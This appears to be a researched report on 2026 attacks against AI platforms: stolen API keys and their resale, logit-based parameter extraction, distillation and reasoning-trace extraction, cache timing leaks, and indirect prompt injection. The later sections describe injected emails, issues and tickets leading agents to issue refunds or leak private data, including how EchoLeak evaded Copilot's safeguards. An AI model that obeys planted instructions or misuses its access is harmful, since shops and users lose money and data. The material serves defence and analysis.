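Comet's break-in was one of many that month. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine other companies that disclosed incidents between 6 and 30 October: Fireworks AI, Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. Some host customers' software or models, and others make coding tools. Read and McCarthy, who work for Wiz, added three more in the first days of November: Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) adds WorkOS.

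The companies gave different causes. Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI said the attackers had obtained credentials. Railway believed the attackers had gained extra privileges in the systems that build its customers' software. Warp pointed to an outside vendor and OpenCode to a "legacy system". Most investigations were ongoing when Read and McCarthy wrote, and only Zeabur had published a full account. Zeabur is closing down because of the incident.

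Andromeda called its breach part of an industry-wide attack. Read and McCarthy found no single vulnerability or supplier behind all the breaches. In the public reports, the intruders all searched for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. Customers who had followed the standard advice to keep keys out of their code were still exposed, because the platform stored the keys for them. The shared target does not prove that the same attacker was responsible, since stolen keys are so easy to sell that several groups could have had the same idea.

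Fireworks AI, OpenCode and Warp also reported signs of an "agent swarm", in which many AI agents attack at once. Such a swarm would help explain how so many companies were compromised within a few weeks, but the three have published little of their evidence.

Early reports of losses came mostly from social media. Some OpenCode users reported bills in the hundreds or thousands of dollars. These platforms also hold keys to things other than AI models, and somebody allegedly stole about $371,000 in cryptocurrency with keys that a customer had stored on Railway.

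### From theft to 800,000 calls

A thief with many stolen keys first has to find out which ones are worth anything. Datadog, a monitoring software company, studied how thieves do this with AWS credentials (summarised in O RLY CYBER, 2026). The thieves' software checks whether a credential still works, then lists the models the credential can reach in different regions. It may also send a tiny prompt and cap the reply at four tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers bill. This test costs almost nothing and is easy to miss. Some tools also check the account's remaining credit, and some look specifically for Anthropic's Claude models.

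Wiz was able to track two keys after they were stolen in the October breaches. Both belonged to businesses and had previously been used heavily from the servers of one of the breached companies. The first key, which Read and McCarthy call Case A, gave access to Amazon Bedrock, a service through which AWS customers use models from many developers. They give this timeline for it.

| When | What happened |
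|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of the theft | In a one-minute sweep of keys stolen from several organisations, somebody sent a test request. Claude Fable 5.1 was unavailable, so the software tried Claude Opus 5.5, which answered. |
| The next four days | A small program made between 14 and 120 calls a day, apparently to check that the key still worked. |
| Four days after the first test | Dozens of internet addresses tried one call per model, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi. Every model answered except Fable. |
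| A few hours later | A script looked up the account's usage limits. Heavy use began from the same address 22 seconds later. |
| The following half hour | A second machine made more than a thousand calls in under a minute to map the limits and models in each region. |
| Thirty hours in all | The thief made about 800,000 calls, and about 90% of them succeeded. Then the owner's side shut off the key. |

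That is more than seven calls a second, day and night. Providers normally slow down or refuse requests from a customer who sends too many, but this key had permission to use Amazon's global routing, which spreads requests over data centres worldwide. Amazon refused only about 6% of the calls for exceeding a limit. Three quarters of the successful calls went to Claude Opus models.

The daily checks on the two keys ran about a minute apart, so a single program was probably watching both. The thief seems to have kept the keys in reserve and made sure they still worked. This left the owner four days in which replacing the key would have prevented nearly all of the abuse, though not the first test, which came sooner than most companies could confirm a breach, let alone warn their customers. Read and McCarthy chose these cases as examples, and other thieves may move faster. The developer with the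 idle prototype had only 40 minutes from the first charge to the last.

### Who resells access, and who buys it

Some criminals who steal keys never use them. Google describes one group that breaks in and collects access, and another that runs "LLM mixers", services that pool stolen keys and sell the use of them. A mixer called Jet Night offers an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month and claims to provide the leading models. Google reasons that nobody could offer this price unless someone else were paying for the computing. To supply this service, one attacker sent over half a million calls through stolen keys in less than eight hours.

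Jet Night has admitted on its public channel to having outages. Google thinks they happen when victims notice the theft and revoke their keys. A reseller with this problem needs a steady supply of spare keys, which would explain why a thief might spend days checking keys without using them.

Besides stolen keys, resellers can use model servers that their owners left open. Pillar Security, another security firm, ran a decoy imitating such servers for 40 days around the end of 2025 and recorded 35,000 attack sessions. Its report, *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), traces some of these sessions to a named operation that sold access through a commercial marketplace, and describes the case as the first of its kind to be made public.

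Low prices alone are weak evidence of theft. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a reseller called CloseRouter advertised GLM, a Chinese model, at $0.053 per million input tokens, 95% below the official API's price of $1.12. Anyone can download GLM, so a reseller could run it on cheap hardware without stealing anything. This explanation does not work for Claude or GPT, which only their developers and a few licensed cloud companies can run.

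The clearest evidence about who buys stolen keys concerns other criminals. According to Pogorelec's summary, the security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026 and found a seller advertising MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool with no model of its own. The buyer pastes in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending cap and gives the tool a list of targets. The key's owner then pays for attacks on other people, and the provider's records link the attacks to the owner's account. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines, so the advertisement is good evidence that the seller expects customers but weaker evidence that the tool works.

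In 2024 Sysdig named two other kinds of customer: people banned by a provider, and people or organisations in sanctioned countries. Both have a reason to use somebody else's account, since no provider will sell them one. A $60 plan would also appeal to ordinary users who want a bargain and don't ask where it comes from. They take a risk, because the reseller can read everything they send.

The most serious allegation is that AI developers are among the buyers. OpenCode and CommandCode both said their attackers wanted to train another model on the answers they obtained, a practice called distillation. Read and McCarthy note that others have accused Chinese AI laboratories in particular of distillation, and they think it increases demand for stolen access. A developer who wanted to copy Claude would need a very large number of answers from Anthropic's best models, which could explain the heavy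 use of Opus in Case A. A busy reseller could explain it equally well, since paying customers also want the best models, and the two can't be distinguished by the volume of calls.

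## What a model's own API reveals about the model

A developer can try to copy Claude or GPT through an ordinary paid account, because anyone who collects enough of a model's answers can learn something about the model. Researchers have calculated some of a model's parameters this way, and companies have trained their own models to imitate the answers. Authentication and authorisation offer little protection, because the caller has an account and asks only for what the provider sells.

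The model's owner has the most to lose. The refund shop is affected mainly by the countermeasures, because providers have withdrawn features and sometimes block legitimate requests.

### How scores give away a layer

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The scores come from the model's last layer, a matrix W with d columns and one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, where d is the model's width. The layer's input is h, a list of d numbers that condenses what the model has computed about the text. The layer multiplies W by h to get the scores, W·h.

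A model's vocabulary size, V, is much larger than its width, d. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of Meta's early LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192. A full list of scores has V entries, but at most d of them are independent.

A toy model with width 2 and a four-word vocabulary shows why this matters. For the three prompts below, h is (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1).

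| Word | Row of W | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| no | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| later | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The attacker sees only the scores, which form one column per prompt. Each score for prompt 3 is twice the corresponding score for prompt 1, minus the one for prompt 2, so the third prompt adds nothing new, and further prompts wouldn't either. The number of independent columns, called the rank, stays at 2, which is the width of the model.

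Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. The attacker instead calculates the singular values of the table, which measure how far the data extends in each independent direction. For the toy model they are about 6.7, 5.5 and 0. In a real model, rounding turns the zeros into tiny numbers, and the width is the number of values before the sudden drop.

The scores also reveal most of W. Prompts 1 and 2 give each word a pair of numbers: (2, 1) for "yes", (1, 3) for "no", (3, 4) for "maybe" and (1, −2) for "later". These pairs are the rows of W multiplied by an unknown 2×2 matrix. The multiplication preserves the relations between the rows, so the row for "maybe" is still the sum of the rows for "yes" and "no". The attacker can't remove the unknown matrix, because a model with a different W and a correspondingly different h would produce exactly the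 same scores.

### The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this argument against commercial models. No provider they knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Each feature seemed harmless alone, but together they let the researchers read the whole list of scores in pieces, by raising a few tokens at a time into the top five.

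The researchers first tried the method on six open models whose widths were public. Its estimate was within one of the true width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model does use only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five of the company's models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
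|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers deleted the weights they had extracted.

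An attacker can't run a model with only its last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for that layer and no obvious way to extract earlier ones. The result mattered because nobody had extracted exact parameters from a deployed language model of this kind before, and because the attack cost less than $20.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper describes the main defenses, all of which make the API less useful to some honest customers. Removing logit bias stops the attack, but developers use it to force output into a fixed format. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that use. Refusing any request that combines logit bias with probabilities makes the attack about ten times more expensive and affects only customers who need both. Adding noise to the scores hides the exact values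 from everyone, including a shop that uses them to judge how sure the model is that an email asks for a refund.

A provider could also limit how many biased requests each customer may send for one prompt. But an attacker can spread requests over many accounts, so the provider would have to compare prompts across all its customers. This would greatly reduce customers' privacy to protect only one layer.

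An API that hides token probabilities but keeps logit bias can still leak the model's scores. An attacker can raise a token's score until the model picks it, then work out the original score from the size of the increase. The best such method needed about 15 times as many requests per score as an attack that could see the probabilities.

### What later research still recovers

APIs now rarely return token probabilities, according to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026). Withholding them is the simplest form of the coarser-output defence, and it has blocked most of the later attacks.

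An API that does return them may leak more than W. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives an algorithm that also recovers parameters of the normalisation step just before the last layer. The number of requests it needs grows with the cube of the model's width. For a width of 4,096, the cube is about 69 billion, so the attack is hardly a practical threat to a large commercial model.

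*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds a similar low-rank pattern in the scores for whole passages, rather than single tokens, without looking at the model's weights. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops a mathematical theory of how to learn a model with this property. The theory is more ambitious than the 2024 attack because it concerns the model's behaviour, but it also starts from scores that most APIs no longer provide.

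Finlayson and colleagues studied a more restrictive API that lists tokens in order of probability without giving the probabilities. Even the order contains information. In the toy model, the score for "yes" is always halfway between the scores for "maybe" and "later", so only 8 of the 24 possible orders can occur. With rankings of the full vocabulary, the researchers could approximately reconstruct the last layer of open models. Limiting the list to a small enough number of top tokens could prevent this.

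A shorter list can still work as a signature, because almost no other model could produce the same order. If somebody publishes weights supposedly stolen from a company, the company's rankings can be used to check whether they are genuine. But the list still has to be long. In one test, distinguishing the open model Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-trained version took the top 2,481 tokens. Few honest customers need more than a handful, so a provider that offered the signature would take on some risk for a feature that customers probably wouldn't miss.

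### Copying a model by training on its answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. It can transfer much of the teacher's ability, though not its parameters, and it needs only the text that the provider has to return. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's outputs without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The requests concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so it could use the grades to train its own model. When Anthropic released a new model during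 MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

These totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which is normal for one developer with a coding agent. A per-account limit low enough to stop the copying would also stop many ordinary customers. Total volume is not a reliable sign of copying either. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth of what the thief in Case A sent through a single stolen key in thirty hours.

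OpenAI's figures show requests spread even more thinly across users. The company noticed a campaign, begun in July 2026, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, about four each, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The figure counts all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. OpenAI attributes the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot AI. Google has documented similar activity without naming anyone, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

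In September 2026 the US government backed the companies' account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three firms Anthropic had named. The agencies say the six firms have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024 and that distillation is the core of their development work.

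That claim is stronger than the details support. The advisory says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, long after R1 came out. Either the dates or the purpose must be wrong for part of the list.

The accusers also compete with the accused, so outside evidence is valuable. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 was given the first sentence of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning about a physics problem. Kimi's visible answer then began with the same heading as Claude's and continued in almost the same words. One example can't establish how much of Kimi came from Claude, but the resemblance is striking for two models that supposedly learned separately.

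### When copying is an attack

A provider can't tell from one request whether a customer is distilling its model. Anthropic published a typical distillation prompt, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but Anthropic considers it an attack when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability.

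Whether distillation is considered acceptable usually depends on the developer's permission. As Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Antidistillation Sampling*, OpenAI has sold distillation as a service within its API. The company objects to unauthorised copying, which it calls adversarial distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observes that such copying often breaks the developer's terms of use.

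Terms of use can be broad, however. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI began to prohibit customers from using its models to write training data, grade answers or select data for a model intended to replace its own, even on someone else's behalf. Suppose the refund shop uses GPT to label 10,000 old emails, then trains a small model on the labels so that it can stop paying for GPT to sort its mail. On a literal reading, the shop has built a replacement, although nobody would call the shop a threat to national security.

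CNAS published a narrower definition, which covers getting round a provider's technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls to develop models for a foreign adversary or for organisations under its jurisdiction. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese company that used it through a reseller to develop its own models would meet this definition, while an American start-up that did the same for itself would not.

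Anthropic's main safety argument is that a copy trained on a model's answers may have the original's skill at hacking or biology without its safeguards. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns what the copy's owner does with the finished model. A customer who collected the answers without breaking any rules could release an equally unsafe copy.

### Protecting the reasoning

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is better training material than the answer alone because it contains the intermediate steps, so providers hide it and show customers a summary.

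Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured how much hiding a model's reasoning hinders copying. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, against 71.8% for one trained on summaries, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student on coding and defensive security work. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit known software flaws, the copy trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% and the copy trained on summaries scored 26.2%. Those scores came from the largest thinking budget, but with about 16,000 tokens the summary-trained copy did better, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. Hiding the reasoning makes copying less effective, especially for long and difficult tasks, but a student can still learn a lot from summaries.

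An agent has to continue its reasoning from one request to the next. To avoid storing that reasoning, providers send it encrypted to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. Panfilov and colleagues showed in August 2026 that a customer could recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the July operators manipulated its models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the encryption.

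Customers' secrets were also at risk. Developers often publish logs of their agents' sessions, and the encrypted blocks look like meaningless characters. Panfilov and colleagues found 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information in 315,320 blocks from public code repositories. Some developers had removed private details from the readable text but could not see that the encrypted part repeated them. The shop should delete such blocks before sharing a log, and replace any key that appeared in a session it has already published.

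Providers have since tied the reasoning more closely to its origin. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI's API discards reasoning if anyone has changed an earlier message in the conversation. Classifiers, small models that sort text, also check requests for extraction attempts and check answers and tool calls for leaked reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning about earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The two models differ in other ways, so the tests don't show how much each defence contributed.

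Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that similar measures have cut distillers' data collection by about 90 to 99 percent. This presumably counts only the collection that Anthropic can recognise. Anthropic also gave up payment for trillions of tokens by turning distillers away, a loss that a struggling provider might not accept.

These defences burden honest developers in three ways. First, many agents shorten old tool results or replace early messages with a summary to save space. With GPT-6.2, this can make the API discard the reasoning that followed, so the model has to redo it. The customer pays for more tokens, waits longer and may get a worse answer. OpenAI recommends only adding to the history, and offers a compression function that preserves the reasoning.

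Second, the classifiers make mistakes. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1% and has charged for blocked requests since 24 September 2026. A customer that sends 100,000 requests a month might have up to 100 of them blocked by mistake and would still pay for them. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's account includes no false-alarm rate, which makes its 0.2% hard to judge, because a classifier that blocked every request would have scored zero.

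The third drawback affects people who supervise agents. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them. O'Shei concedes that reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but it is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. If the refund agent pays the same customer twice, the shop has only a summary to work from, because the provider keeps the full reasoning. This objection seems right to me for agents that move money, and no provider has yet offered a good answer to it.

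### Altered answers and identity checks

A provider can also leave the reasoning visible but make it less useful for training. Savani and colleagues change the probabilities with which a model picks each token, so that its reasoning still leads to good answers but teaches a student badly. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite the reasoning after the model produces it. Their method can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that could later show where a student's training data came from. *Protecting the Trace* criticises existing techniques for needing heavy retraining or a stand-in for a student the defender can only guess at.

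The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and advise companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. This is risky for honest customers. A developer can see and report the error from a blocked request, but a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. The refund agent might misread a policy and refuse a valid claim. The same advisory says industrial distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so they may notice the change before the shop does.

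Identity checks happen earlier, when somebody opens an account. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Students and new companies must now prove more before they can start. The checks also work poorly against resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

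### Timing and shared caches

An API's response time can reveal information even when the reply doesn't. Providers often cache the results of processing the beginning of a prompt, so the model can skip that work and reply sooner when another request begins with the same text. If customers share the cache, a fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured reply times at commercial providers and detected caches shared between customers at seven of them, including OpenAI. OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture of its embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching, but the timings gave evidence that it was a decoder-only transformer, the design that most chatbots use.

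The refund shop is partly protected because such caches match text only from the beginning of a request, and its agent's requests begin with the shop's own instructions. A competitor would have to guess those instructions almost word for word before learning anything about a customer's email. The instructions would be easier to guess if the shop had copied them from a public template.

The provider can fix the timing leak by giving each customer a separate cache. Two customers who send the same long public document then each wait for the model to process it, but a customer that mostly repeats its own text keeps nearly all of its savings. Delaying every fast reply would also hide the difference in response time, but customers would lose the speed they wanted from the cache. Small random delays are a weaker defence, because an attacker can repeat the measurement and average them out.

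## Agents tricked into misusing their own access

An attacker with no stolen key and no open server to exploit can still email the refund agent. If the model follows instructions in the email, the attacker indirectly uses the agent's credentials without seeing them.

### From an email to a refund

Suppose a customer has bought a ten-dollar mug and a $400 coffee machine, and both arrived in perfect order. The customer writes that the mug was broken. Further down, the email has a paragraph that looks like a note from the shop's finance team, with an instruction to refund the coffee machine as well. If the attack works, it goes like this:

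1. The mail provider delivers the email, which contains no malware and no suspicious links.
2. The agent's software fetches the email with the mailbox token and adds the text to the conversation.
3. The model reads the shop's instructions and the email together, treats the paragraph as part of its task and writes a tool call for a $400 refund.
4. The agent's software executes the tool call with the shop's payments key.
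5. The payments API finds that the key is valid, that it permits refunds and that nobody has refunded this charge before. It returns the money to the customer's card.

Only step 3 went wrong. A well-written database program sends its query and the customer's name separately, so a strange name can't change the query. But a language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text. Developers train models to rank the shop's instructions above text that a tool returns, but training only makes them more likely to do so. Nordic APIs adds that filtering the input, the usual protection against hostile data, works poorly here because the same request can be phrased in so many ways.

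This is an indirect injection, since the instruction arrives inside something the model reads while doing its job. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction. Indirect injections can also come from a web page, a delivery note in an order record, another agent's answer or an outside supplier's tool description.

The customer's lie about the mug is ordinary fraud and might fool a human clerk too. The fake note works differently because it appears to carry the shop's own authority. A clerk would probably wonder why the finance team was writing from a customer's address.

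### Why the payments API and a gateway let it through

The refund request would have been identical if the coffee machine really had been broken, because the sentence that caused the refund is never sent outside the shop's systems.

Many companies put their services behind an API gateway, a server that checks credentials, limits request rates and blocks known attack patterns. The agent's refund request would pass these checks because it is well formed and comes from the usual machine, at a normal rate, for a plausible amount. To block it, the gateway would need the contents of the email and the shop's refund policy.

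Better credentials don't solve this. A narrower scope would stop the refund agent from creating new charges, but it would still need permission to issue refunds. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes a system that verifies which person is behind each message, but concedes that an injection acting under that person's authority passes the check. In that case, only rules about the call itself can limit the damage, such as a maximum amount checked before the call runs.

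The problem can also spread from one agent to another. Even if the shop's order-search agent has no permission to issue refunds, an injection can make it ask the refund agent for one. The refund agent then receives the request from an agent it normally works with.

### What an attacker needs to steal data

A wrongful refund is enough to cost the shop money, but an attacker who wants to steal other customers' data must also get the data out. Willison (2025) calls the three conditions needed for such a theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out.

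The refund agent meets all three conditions because it can search every order, read email from anyone, and reply. An attacker could email it instructions to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply. To prevent this, the shop could try to remove any one of the conditions.

| Condition removed | Change to the refund agent | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The order search returns only orders that belong to the verified sender | Get a refund that the shop doesn't owe |
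| Exposure to untrusted text | Customers choose an order and a reason from menus, and the model sees nothing they wrote | Choose a false reason |
| A way to send data out | The agent has no email or web tools, and staff write the replies | Get a refund that the shop doesn't owe, or damage order records if the agent can edit them |

The first change looks like the best trade-off for this shop, since a customer with a broken mug rarely needs to know about anyone else's order. However, the shop has to verify the sender by more than the visible "From" address on an email, which anyone can forge.

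Removing untrusted text protects against both theft and wrongful refunds, but it also removes most of the agent's usefulness. Some untrusted text is also easy to miss, because the order search returns customer names, gift messages and couriers' notes, which may contain instructions too.

It is hard to block every channel through which an agent can leak data, because almost anything an outsider can see can carry it. In cases from 2025, data left through an image, a proposed code change and a support ticket. Blocking these channels also would not stop an agent from being tricked into issuing a refund, which requires no outgoing message to the attacker.

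### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anybody can email an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs used such an email to get data out of the organisation.

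The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover. Copilot then retrieved the email along with the company's own material. Following the attacker's instructions, the model put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image in its reply. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information out. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

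Four safeguards failed. A classifier meant to catch injections missed this one because the researchers had phrased the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Work emails are full of instructions to their recipients, so such an injection is hard to detect without blocking legitimate messages. The researchers also got past Microsoft's removal of outside links and its limits on which sites the page could load images from. Finally, they kept Copilot from citing the malicious email as a source, because a citation might have alerted the employee.

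Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. As far as Ravia knows, no setting could have prevented the attack, so customers depended entirely on Microsoft to fix it. A later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), proposes several layers of protection, including separating outside text from internal data and restricting what the model's output can do.

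### GitHub and Supabase

GitHub stores code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a typical public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a malicious issue can trick an agent with access to both kinds of repository into misusing that access.

The researchers created a public repository with a simple Pacman game, and private repositories with personal projects. They posted a malicious issue on the public one. The user then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). This revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

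The agent's tools worked as GitHub had designed them, and the user had given them valid access. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its MCP server alone. By default, the app asked the user to confirm each tool call, but many people choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing the calls.

Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. In the demonstration, this rule would have blocked access to the private data as soon as the agent opened the public repository. It would also stop developers from using an agent to copy a bug fix from one project to another. The company sells a product that enforces such rules, but a development team could write this one itself.

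GitHub (2025) later announced, in August 2025, that its remote MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for credentials. The scan would catch an API key that an agent was about to publish, but presumably not a salary or a planned move, which look like ordinary text.

The demonstration most similar to the refund shop example involves Supabase, a company that hosts databases. A developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains an attacker's instructions. Willison, describing work by the security firm General Analysis, explains that Cursor connects to the database with a role that bypasses the rules about which rows each user may read. Cursor could therefore read private tables and, according to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), write their contents back into the ticket, where the attacker could see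 them.

In this case, one MCP server met all three conditions. A read-only database credential would have blocked that route for leaking data, and a role subject to the row-level access rules would have limited the data the agent could steal.

These demonstrations by researchers don't show how often criminals do the same, and they used models that developers have since replaced. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of a newer model, Claude Fable 5, in which a coding agent was asked to summarise a repository containing only a simple README file. The agent could still run untrusted code without asking. Out of ten runs, it examined the code carefully and refused in two, and Anthropic's safety classifiers reacted in four. The older Opus 4.8 ran the code more reliably.

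### How often attacks succeed on 2026 models

Indirect injections are much harder to stop than direct ones. In OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Sol from October 2026, the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one in 10,000 direct injections succeeded, compared with about one in 35 indirect ones.

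PromptArmor, a security company, made a wider comparison in *FrontierBreach*. It took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, GDPval, and added attacks based on ones it had found in real products. In one task, the agent analyses a portfolio of bonds and recommends a trading strategy. An attack succeeds if the agent leaks data, helps to install ransomware or makes some other unauthorised change.

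| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap, so their order could easily be chance, but the gap between either of them and Grok 4.5 is too large to be easily explained that way. Some developers have made rapid progress. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.3%, and Grok improved by 58 points between the two versions in the table. But newer models aren't always safer. Kimi K3 scored 31.4%, well below the newer K3.1 Pro.

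PromptArmor designed its attacks to succeed against the best models, and advertises that they succeed more often than other benchmarks' attacks. Its rates are therefore probably higher than a shop would see from random hostile emails, and closer to what a skilled attacker could achieve. The results are labeled "k=5", which may mean that an attack counted as successful if any of five tries worked. If so, the rate for a single try would be much lower, around 2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

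### What happens when an attacker can try again

The customer who wants a free coffee machine can send another email if the first one fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of n independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With OpenAI's figure of 2.87% for p, the chance grows like this:

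| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 24 | 50% |
| 50 | 77% |
| 100 | 95% |

The calculation assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that attempts are independent, but neither is quite true. A model that resists an email once will probably resist a near copy, so repetition is less useful than the table suggests. An attacker who learns from the replies and rewrites the email can do better. The shop may also notice the odd messages and block the sender.

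Figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 can be used to check the formula. In a test where the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt to trick the model succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. From that rate, the formula predicts a 98% chance of success by the 20th attempt and near certainty by the 200th. The actual rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, which is lower than predicted but more than four times the single-attempt rate. With safeguards, it was 57.1%. The formula presumably overstated the risk because no attempt worked in some test situations, while early attempts worked in others.

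The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. To interpret an attack success rate, a company therefore needs to know which tools the model had during the test.

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. If one email has a 2.87% chance of working on a typical shop, sending it to 1,000 shops would produce about 29 successes on average. That average holds even if the outcomes are correlated, but the actual number could then vary much more. If every shop used the same model, for example, the email might work on far more than 29 shops or on none.

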